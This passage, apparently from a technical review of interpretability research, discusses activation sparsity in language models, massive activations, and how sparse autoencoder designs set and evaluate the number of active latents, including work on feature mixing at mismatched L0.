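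Part of the improvement comes from letting the number of units vary between tokens. Liu and colleagues gave each layer a fixed threshold instead of a fixed number of units to keep. The share of hidden units removed in a layer ranged from about 64% to 81% across tokens, excluding the top and bottom tenths. For the same average computation, this scored 1.8 points higher than keeping the same number of units for every token.

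Song and colleagues found that many SiLU gates stay close to some nonzero value on most tokens, which makes zero the wrong reference point for them. They therefore subtracted each gate's median and removed the units whose gates were closest to their medians. When a gate is at its median, its unit is a linear function of the input, so one precomputed matrix can replace the contribution of all such units.

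When Song and colleagues removed the smallest activations from Llama-3.1-8B to reach 60% sparsity, its average accuracy was 41.3%. Subtracting the medians first raised this to 51.8% at the same sparsity. Their full method, which also rotates the residual stream, reached 57.1%. The original model's accuracy was 63.9%. Subtracting the median resembles Rolls and Tovee's subtraction of spontaneous firing rates, which also made responses look sparser. In both cases, a unit can be far from zero on every input but vary little between inputs. The constant part of its output still matters, so the extra matrix has to supply it.

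Retraining can increase sparsity further. Yin and Li restricted models to 15% to 25% of their hidden units for each token. The other units received no gradient for that token, so the model learned to rely on the selected ones.

### Massive activations

All these methods except median subtraction treat large activations as important and small ones as dispensable. A few activations in the residual stream show that size can be misleading. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one with an absolute value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced about 40,000 stream activations at a given layer, and at most four of them were massive. In one example, the four had absolute values of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2.

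The massive activations in this model always occurred in the same two coordinates of the stream. They appeared on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break. They emerged abruptly in the second layer and kept nearly the same values until layer 30. Other models have them in different coordinates, and some have them only on the first token.

The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead gave an accuracy of 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. The model needs the massive activations, but they act as constants and carry almost no information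 about the particular text. They also cause later layers to direct much of their attention to the tokens that have them, a pattern called an attention sink.

Massive activations can make a vector look extremely sparse. Suppose two of a vector's 4,096 entries have absolute values of 2,600 and 1,500, and the rest have absolute values of 0.2. The two large entries hold 83% of the L1 norm, so a top-p rule with p = 0.8 keeps only those two and removes 99.95% of the entries. Without them, the same rule would remove 20%. A threshold set as a share of the largest entry has the same problem.

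In LLaMA2-7B this affects only one or two tokens per text, so it would hardly change an average over a long text. But Szatkowski and colleagues saw unusually high sparsity in some layers of Gemma3-27B, particularly in the gate, and attribute it to massive activations. Some entries came out as zero at p = 1, where the rule should keep everything, because rounding erased the smallest values when they were added to the largest. They did not investigate further, so the high gate figure for this model may partly reflect a few outliers.

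According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLP layers produce these large values when a token's vector points in a particular direction. The gate and the up-projection then both grow with the input, so doubling the input roughly quadruples their product. The large values persist because later layers only add to the stream. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also traces them to certain MLP layers, but reports that an explanation proposed earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

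Changes to the architecture can shrink massive activations, but eliminating them is harder. In a small pilot experiment, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that adding a gate to the attention layers reduced the average largest value from 74.9 to 36.2. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that, in models with a separate, protected channel for the answer, massive activations reappeared inside that channel, and pressure to make the channel sparse intensified them. Intensifying them could increase sparsity as measured by concentration, even though the model would only have a larger constant.

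### Is the residual stream sparse?

Bai and Ma's model, CRATE, uses ReLU to make its token vectors sparse, yet it appeared denser than a comparable GPT-2 model. The comparison measured different things in the two models, token vectors in CRATE and MLP hidden units in GPT-2. In explaining the result, Bai and Ma write that the representations in standard transformers, once each layer has added its output to the residual stream, "are not sparse at all". This follows from the architecture, since nothing in a standard transformer sets the stream's coordinates to zero.

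Removal experiments also give little reason to call the stream sparse along its coordinates. The MLP input is the normalised stream, and its critical sparsity was 28% to 54%, lower than that of the intermediate vector in all thirteen models. Because the entries are roughly normally distributed, zeroing the smallest 30% to 50% removes only about 1.5% to 7% of the squared length, which a dense vector would also tolerate.

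Tokens with massive activations are the main exception. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shows that normalisation turns their vectors into sparse inputs that are nearly the same for every text. At these tokens, the stream is sparsest and carries the least information about the text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) identifies three coordinates with massive activations in each of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, with values 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size.

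The stream might be sparser along other axes than along its own coordinates. Song and colleagues removed half of the coordinates of the inputs to the attention and gate matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, which caused an average relative squared error of 2.11% in the outputs. Rotating the stream to the directions in which activations vary most reduced the error to 1.33%, and a rotation that also took the weights into account reduced it to 0.70%. After the first rotation, half of the directions accounted for 84% of the variance.

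This shows that some directions matter less than others, which is low dimensionality rather than sparsity. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found a more extreme case on narrowly constrained prompts, where the part of the stream through which the model's prediction becomes readable had fewer than 20 effective dimensions. A sparse representation could also use many more directions than the stream has coordinates. A rotation can't reveal those extra directions, because it replaces the axes with the same number of new ones. Researchers can look for them with sparse autoencoders, but part of the stream may not be sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found evidence that a subspace of the stream in Gemma 2 2B is itself dense.

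## How sparse is the code of a sparse autoencoder?

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders so that between ten and a few hundred latents are active on each token, out of a dictionary of tens of thousands or more. They largely choose these numbers, unlike the active fractions of ReLU networks. Using fewer active latents makes the reconstruction less accurate, so researchers must decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

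### How each design sets the number of active latents

The obvious approach is to penalise L0 during training, but gradient descent can't lower it directly. A small change in a latent's activation doesn't change the number of nonzero latents unless it crosses zero, so the gradient of L0 is zero almost everywhere. Bricken and colleagues penalised the L1 norm of the code instead:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

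The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, fᵢ is the activation of latent i, which is never negative. A larger coefficient λ gives a sparser code. The columns of the decoder must have length 1. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without making the code sparser.

The L1 penalty also makes the active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose x consists of a single feature with strength a, and one latent has exactly the right direction. If its activation is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. The derivative, −2(a − f) + λ, is zero at

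f = a − λ/2

If a feature's strength a is less than λ/2, the best activation is zero. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 gets an activation of 4.5, one of strength 0.6 gets 0.1, and one of strength 0.4 gets zero. The penalty removes weak features, as intended, but it also lowers the activations of the remaining features by λ/2.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by keeping the same latents active on each token and adjusting only their values to reconstruct the input as well as possible. In autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the values rose on average, so they had been too low. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction accuracy between these autoencoders and designs without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty also leads to worse directions or a worse choice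 of active latents.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how active they are. In their Gated design, latent i is active if its gate value gᵢ is positive, and a second calculation with its own scale and offset gives its activation. The loss is

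loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ max(gᵢ, 0) + ‖x − x̂₉‖²

where x̂₉ is a reconstruction from the positive gate values alone. The penalty applies only to the gates, so it doesn't shrink the activations. The last term trains the gates to detect latents that help with reconstruction. Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as the L1 design for a similar quality of reconstruction.

JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a learned threshold θ. The latent outputs z if z is above θ and zero otherwise. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used this design for a large suite of autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, with the loss

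loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ L0

In the one-latent example, the L0 penalty adds λ to the loss whenever the latent is active, whatever the size of its activation. If a² is greater than λ, the best activation is a, and otherwise it is zero. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 keeps its full value. A feature of strength 0.6 gets no activation, because dropping it adds only 0.36 to the error and removes a penalty of 1. Since L0 has no useful gradient, training adjusts the thresholds with an approximate gradient, based on values very close to a threshold.

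In all three designs, L0 depends on λ only indirectly, so researchers train several autoencoders with different values of λ and measure the L0 of each. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this trial and error by replacing the JumpReLU penalty with λ(2/L\*)(L0 − L\*)², where L\* is the target number of active latents. This penalty also rises when L0 falls below the target.

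TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues used, keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so L0 is k on every token. The loss needs no sparsity penalty, so there is no shrinkage. But the dictionary adapts to the chosen k. When Gao and colleagues let trained autoencoders use many more latents than they had used in training, reconstruction got worse.

A fixed k is wasteful if some tokens need fewer latents than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the nk largest latent values across a batch of n tokens. Suppose k = 2 and two tokens have the latent values (5, 4, 3, 0.5) and (2, 1, 0.2, 0.1). TopK keeps two latents for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a single threshold replaces the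 comparison within a batch. This threshold is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

| Design | Which latents are active | Sparsity penalty | How L0 is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Those above zero | λ × sum of activations | Through λ |
| Gated | Those with a positive gate | λ × sum of positive gate values | Through λ |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | λ × L0, or a quadratic penalty | Through λ, or by aiming at a target |
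| TopK | The k largest on each token | None | Exactly k on every token |
| BatchTopK | The nk largest in a batch of n tokens | None | k on average |

### Typical values of L0

Several companies have published suites of autoencoders, often with one for every layer of a model. *Gemma Scope* covers Gemma 2, and *Gemma Scope 2* covers Gemma 3. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers three models trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 with k between 32 and 512. The table gives the share of active latents for those with 131,072 latents.

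| Autoencoders | Latents in the dictionary | L0 | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, one layer of Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 to 524,288 | About 50 | 0.31% to 0.01% |
| GPT-4 | 131,072 | 32 to 512 | 0.02% to 0.39% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 16,384 to about 1 million | 10 to 150 | 0.001% to 0.9% |
| Qwen-Scope | 32,768 to 131,072 | 50 or 100 | 0.06% to 0.31% |
| He and colleagues | 16,384 or 65,536 | 80 or 160 | 0.12% to 0.98% |

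The shares are much smaller than the 2.7% of units active in T5-Base, but they depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary lowers the share even if L0 stays the same, as L0 did in the six Gemma Scope autoencoders in the first row, which all had the same λ. Comparing L0 with the size of the residual stream is more informative. The autoencoder approximates the 3,584 coordinates of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream with about 50 nonzero values.

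The L0 values also don't show whether larger models represent more features at once. The Qwen Team used the same two values, 50 and 100, for models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. For most uses of Gemma Scope 2, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 latents with an L0 of 30 to 60, or 0.01% to 0.02% of the latents. This is practical advice about which autoencoder to download, and the same models also have autoencoders with an L0 of 10 and 150.

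### Plotting sparsity against reconstruction

Because L0 is adjustable, it means little without the quality of the reconstruction. Researchers usually train autoencoders with several levels of sparsity and plot L0 against one of these measures:

- *Unexplained variance* is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. Variance explained is one minus this.
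- *Added loss* is the increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.
- *Loss recovered* compares the added loss with the increase from setting the activation to zero. If zeroing adds 10 to the loss and the reconstruction adds 0.2, the loss recovered is 98%.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the unexplained variance of their GPT-4 autoencoders. With n latents, k of them active,

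error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks to zero as the dictionary grows, and the second doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. The formula gives these values:

| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Each row is one curve on such a plot. With 32 active latents, a dictionary with eight times as many latents reaches about the same error as the smaller one does with 128. The last row is an extrapolation, but it suggests that part of the activation can't be rebuilt from a few directions, however many there are to choose from. Gao and colleagues suggest that this part may be unstructured noise or may have some other kind of structure.

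How good a reconstruction looks depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4, the loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computation. The percentage is so high because loss recovered uses zeroing the residual stream as its baseline, and zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction is far better.

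Reconstruction error and added loss can also rank autoencoders differently. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, but a lower added loss only at 16. In the Gemma Scope suite, unexplained variance was similar for the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers, but added loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because all later layers depend on the stream, while each layer adds only a small part to it.

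A better curve means that an autoencoder compresses activations more efficiently, but researchers disagree about whether it also means that the latents match the model's features.

### The density histogram

Researchers often publish a histogram of how frequently each latent is active. The horizontal axis shows this frequency, or density, on a logarithmic scale, and the height of each bar is the number of latents in that range. A latent at −1 is active on one token in 10, and a latent at −5 on one in 100,000. On a linear scale, almost all the latents would fall into the first bar.

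The tallest bars don't necessarily account for most of the activity, because one latent at −1 contributes as much to the average L0 as 1,000 latents at −4. The left end depends on the sample size, as with the dead neurons in OPT. Lieberum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens.

In their histograms, most latents had lower densities when the dictionary was larger. The average density has to fall as the dictionary grows, because the densities still add up to an L0 of about 50. A small cluster of latents was still active on a very large share of tokens.

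Dead latents, which are never active, don't appear on a logarithmic axis because their activation frequency is zero, which has no logarithm. They are a common problem in large dictionaries. They get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so they can't recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They also cite an earlier autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

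To reduce the number of dead latents, Gao and colleagues started training with encoder weights that matched the decoder's directions, and they added a small extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead, but that is still more than a million. The Qwen Team used the same extra loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its autoencoders.

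Some latents almost never activate. Bricken and colleagues found that the latents in their autoencoders formed two separate groups on a density histogram, one with extremely low densities. In a later research note, Anthropic researchers wrote that most latents in very wide autoencoders ended up in the low-density group, and that latents in this group had no obvious interpretation. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* found no completely dead latents, but more than half were in a cluster where each latent was active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda concluded that the latents in this cluster were all essentially the same latent.

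These rarely active latents may be dying slowly. A latent's weights change only when it is active, so the less often it is active, the longer it takes to die completely. Such latents barely affect the average L0, even if they make up most of the dictionary. For example, 100,000 latents that are each active on one token in 100,000 add only 1 to the average.

### What else an average L0 leaves out

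The average also doesn't show how much the number of active latents varies between tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found that this number ranged from one to more than 80 in a BatchTopK autoencoder. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker at the beginning of a text, which carries little information. A TopK autoencoder with the same average would have used the same number of latents for every token, including that marker.

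L0 also doesn't measure the size of activations, and in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, many active latents seem to contribute little. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak penalty and then keeping only the largest latents was sometimes more efficient than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. They also used short patterns of tokens to try to predict when latents would be active. For TopK autoencoders, the patterns correctly predicted more than 1.5 times as many of the activations as for L1 autoencoders of the same size and similar L0, with only slightly more false alarms. Two codes with the same L0 can therefore differ in how many of their activations have a simple explanation.

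L0 doesn't measure the information needed to identify which latents are active. Identifying one latent out of 16 takes 4 bits, while identifying one out of a million takes about 20. If L0 were the only goal, the best autoencoder would have an enormous dictionary with a separate latent for every activation vector. As Gao and colleagues point out, this would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, but we would learn nothing from it.

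### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose comparing autoencoders by description length, the number of bits needed to send the code to someone who already has the decoder. For a dictionary of D latents, an upper limit is roughly

description length = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits used for the value of each active latent, and log₂ D is the number used to name it. A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With B = 7, each active latent takes 7 + 14.6 = 21.6 bits, so a token takes 1,405 bits.

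| Code | Values sent per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| GPT-2's activation vector itself | 768 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

The activation vector needs no bits to name its coordinates because they are all sent in order. In the last row, the dictionary has 50,257¹²⁸ latents, so naming one takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but that comes from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The autoencoder has the shortest code with either figure, although the comparison favours it because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

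The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by noting that the decoder is sent only once, so with enough data it adds a negligible number of bits per token. That is reasonable for a decoder with 25,000 latents, but not for one with 50,257¹²⁸. If the formula included the decoder, the last row would need far more bits than the others.

Description length is most useful for comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. By the formula for GPT-4, 128 active latents out of 16,384 give about the same error as 32 out of 131,072. With B = 7, the first code takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 bits and the second takes 32 × 24 = 768. Making the dictionary eight times larger adds only 3 bits per active latent, so a larger dictionary shortens the description as long as it noticeably lowers L0.

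Ayonrinde and colleagues compared the description lengths of autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits with equal error. Those with small dictionaries and a high L0 learned tiny fragments of digits, while those with large dictionaries and a low L0 learned latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description length was between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

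L0 and description length can also disagree about whether to split features. Suppose two on/off features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". Splitting always lowers L0, because an input with both features then activates one latent instead of two. Description length here is the sum of the latents' entropies, which is the shortest average code length if each latent is sent separately.

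| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting, which gives a combination of features its own latent, shortens the code when the features usually occur together but lengthens it when they are independent. Minimizing description length therefore limits splitting, while minimizing L0 does not.

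Description length has practical disadvantages. It depends on how precisely one sends the values, and finding the best autoencoder requires training many with the same reconstruction error. A short code isn't necessarily easy for people to understand, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that each latent make sense independently of the others. The autoencoder suites released in 2026 still use L0 to describe sparsity.

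### When one direction dominates

Massive activations, the few huge and nearly constant values in the residual stream, distort the usual evaluation of autoencoders. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models they examined. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well explains most of the variance, even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

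Let w be the dominant direction's share of the variance. Since the error along that direction is negligible, nearly all the error comes from the remaining share, 1 − w, and

unexplained variance outside the direction ≈ total unexplained variance / (1 − w)

An autoencoder with 64 active latents explained 99.96% of the total variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The usual measure understated this error by a factor of about 890. Across the models, 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction was unexplained.

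The dominant direction also affects which latents seem important. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the language model's loss rose. They trained several autoencoders on the same activations, each with different random starting weights, and checked whether each latent had a close match in another run. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One would instead expect the latents that matter most to the model to be the easiest to find again.

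This happens because the same large vector can be built in many ways. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 10 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with activation 10, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution if both fit within the limit of k latents, so different runs end up with different sets of latents. Setting the first of the two latents to zero leaves (5, −8.7), which is wrong in both coordinates, so the latent looks very important even though it has no meaning on its own.

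Two further results support this account. In four models, removing only the part of an important latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the original damage, as expected if that part had been cancelling something. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in autoencoders for three models had directions partly aligned with the dominant one, so an L0 of 64 on such a token doesn't mean that 64 features are present.

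An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because its activations add up to 10 instead of 20. Adding a small one to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The same pattern appears across designs:

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
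|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 6% | 18% | 12% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

The last five columns give the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in other runs. One of the Gated runs for Qwen-2.5-7B failed, so the Gated figure for that model is less reliable. The newer designs avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, but in doing so most of them also lose the penalty's tendency to favor a single latent.

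This affects some published suites more than others. Error outside the dominant direction was typically nearly equal to the total unexplained variance in the original Gemma Scope, 2.1 times as high in Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times as high in Qwen-Scope. The last figure is somewhat unfair to Qwen-Scope, because the Qwen Team had removed extremely large activations before training. When Delisle and Tan removed them from the test data too, the difference almost disappeared.

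In the Qwen3 autoencoders of He and colleagues, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally reduced the added loss. Massive activations could partly explain this, at least in the residual stream, because they would keep the variance explained high at either L0.

Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred from one run to the next from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With the same number of active latents, the error outside the dominant direction fell by up to 33.9%. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of latents recurred, so massive activations don't explain most of the differences between runs.

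## Is there a correct number of active latents?

Most researchers treat L0 as a free choice, limited only by how much reconstruction accuracy they are willing to lose. *AudioSAE* (2026), for example, tried 25, 50, 75, 100 and 200 active latents on audio models and settled on 50.

The blog post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* splits this view into two assumptions. One is that, of two autoencoders with the same L0, the one that reconstructs more accurately is better. The other is that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reject both in *Sparse but Wrong*. They argue that an autoencoder whose L0 doesn't match the number of features present learns the wrong directions, so its latents don't correspond to single features.

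Nobody knows the features of a real language model, so they first tested this on synthetic data. They chose a set of feature directions, decided how often each feature is active, and added up the active ones to produce each activation vector. The average number of active features per input is the true L0 of the data.

### Training on known features

The smallest dataset has five features with perpendicular directions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK autoencoders because these let them set the average L0 directly, including to non-integer values.

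The latents matched the five features perfectly with an L0 of 2, but with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each also contained some of feature 0's direction. The second run had started from the correct dictionary, so training moved the autoencoder away from it.

When the correlations were negative, the four latents contained a *negative* amount of feature 0. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features. Mixing increased with the strength of the correlation and as L0 fell further below 2. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

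Negative mixing could be common in language models because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

The paper's larger dataset has 50 features with random correlations. The most common feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 is 11. (The paper states that the frequencies fall evenly between those two values, but then they would add up to only 9.9, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) The table shows what autoencoders with 50 latents learned.

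| L0 | Latents |
|---|---|
| 5 | All of them mix features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | All 50 match the true features |
| 18 | Some mix features, but many are still correct |

An L0 that is too high causes errors for a different reason than one that is too low. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post about a similar dataset with 20 features, suggests that an autoencoder with more active latents than it needs can reconstruct its input perfectly in several ways, so it may learn a wrong one. In that dataset, too high an L0 mainly damaged the latents for rare features.

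An L0 that is too low is also harder to correct than one that is too high. In the 50-feature dataset, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one run with an L0 of 20 and another with an L0 of 2, and moved both gradually to 11. The run that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the run that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

### Why a lower error rewards the wrong features

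At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73 on the 50-feature data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an autoencoder by hand from the true features and limited it to the same L0, which gave an error of 4.88. An average of 11 features are active per input, so the hand-built autoencoder has to leave out about six. Each omitted feature has a strength of about 1 and adds the square of that strength to the error.

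A simplified version of their proof shows how mixing reduces this error. Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has direction (0, 1). The input is (1, 0) 40% of the time, (1, 1) 40% of the time and (0, 0) the remaining 20%. Only one latent may be active at a time.

| Direction of the active latent | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the correct one | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
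| (0.83, 0.55), a mixture | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixture reconstructs feature 1 less accurately when it occurs alone, but it recovers most of feature 2 when both are present.

A second theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose we tilt the latent for feature i slightly towards feature j by adding an amount ε of j's direction. If both features are active but j's own latent is not, the error falls by about 2ε times the product of their strengths. If j is absent, or its latent is active too, the error rises only in proportion to ε². With strengths of 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error falls by about 0.2 in the first case and rises by 0.01 or 0.02 in the others. For a small enough tilt, the fall always outweighs the rise. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error when some inputs have more active features than the number of latents the autoencoder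 may use.

This theorem predicts positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together, but the five-feature autoencoders showed no mixing when features were uncorrelated and negative mixing when they were negatively correlated. The mismatch is probably because the theorem leaves out the constant vectors in the encoder and decoder. The decoder's constant vector can supply the average amount of every missing feature. Mixing a missing feature into a latent then reduces the error only if that feature is more or less common than average when the latent is active, which depends on correlation.

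An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two independent features. The latent matched the more common feature, and the constant vector contained 0.2 of the other feature, which was active on 20% of inputs.

The constant vector also makes the comparison between 2.73 and 4.88 slightly unfair, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set it to zero in the autoencoder they built by hand. By a rough estimate, the best constant vector would lower that autoencoder's error to about 4.2, so most of the gap would remain.

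### What this means for sparsity-reconstruction plots

At every L0 below 11, the trained autoencoders reconstructed the 50-feature data better than the one with the correct features. Even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents were almost unrelated to the features, they would look better than the correct dictionary on a plot of L0 against error. If someone invented a training method that found a language model's true features, such a plot could lead researchers to reject it.

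This weakens many comparisons between designs, because a lower reconstruction error is evidence of better latents only if L0 is high enough. For example, Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU at no more than 64 active latents. If the true L0 is higher than that, some of BatchTopK's advantage in reconstruction could come from more mixing.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Mixing also occurs when an autoencoder has too few latents in total, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. In another of their one-latent experiments, feature 2 was active on 20% of the inputs where feature 1 was active, and on no others. The latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as the correct one would be.

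A larger dictionary reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for US cities might fail to activate on "New York" because a separate latent for New York also represents the fact that it is a US city. Hedging comes from reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity, since activating one latent instead of two makes the code sparser.

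The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data. They expected these latents to represent the 25 most common features, whose densities add up to 7.6. The latents were most accurate near an L0 of 7.6, although hedging still mixed some of the other features into them.

The correct L0 for an autoencoder is therefore roughly the number of active features among those its dictionary can hold, not the total number active in the network. A larger dictionary should have a higher L0, but in published suites L0 often doesn't increase with dictionary size. For example, the six Gemma Scope autoencoders described earlier all have an L0 of about 50, although the largest has 32 times as many latents as the smallest.

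To measure hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now got its own latent, the old latent's direction should change along the new latent's direction. They measured this change and subtracted the change along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present with 65,536.

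L0 had only a minor effect in this test. Hedging seemed to increase at very low L0 in BatchTopK autoencoders, but far less than it did in small dictionaries. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later paper, because the test adds latents to the dictionary without allowing more of them to be active at once and may therefore not detect mixing that a low L0 causes.

### A score that doesn't require known features

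Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to detect mixing in real models. Let dᵢ be the dictionary direction of latent i and h the number of latents. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions:

score = 2 / (h(h − 1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

If the true features are perpendicular, a correct dictionary scores zero. The score rises if many latents contain some of the same common feature, because their directions then overlap. For example, two latents that each contain 0.3 of a third feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one contains 0.3 and the other −0.3, the similarity is −0.09, which raises the score by the same amount because the formula uses absolute values.

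In superposition, even the true features overlap slightly. Random directions in an n-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 1/√n, or 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. So the score can't reach zero, but mixing should still raise it.

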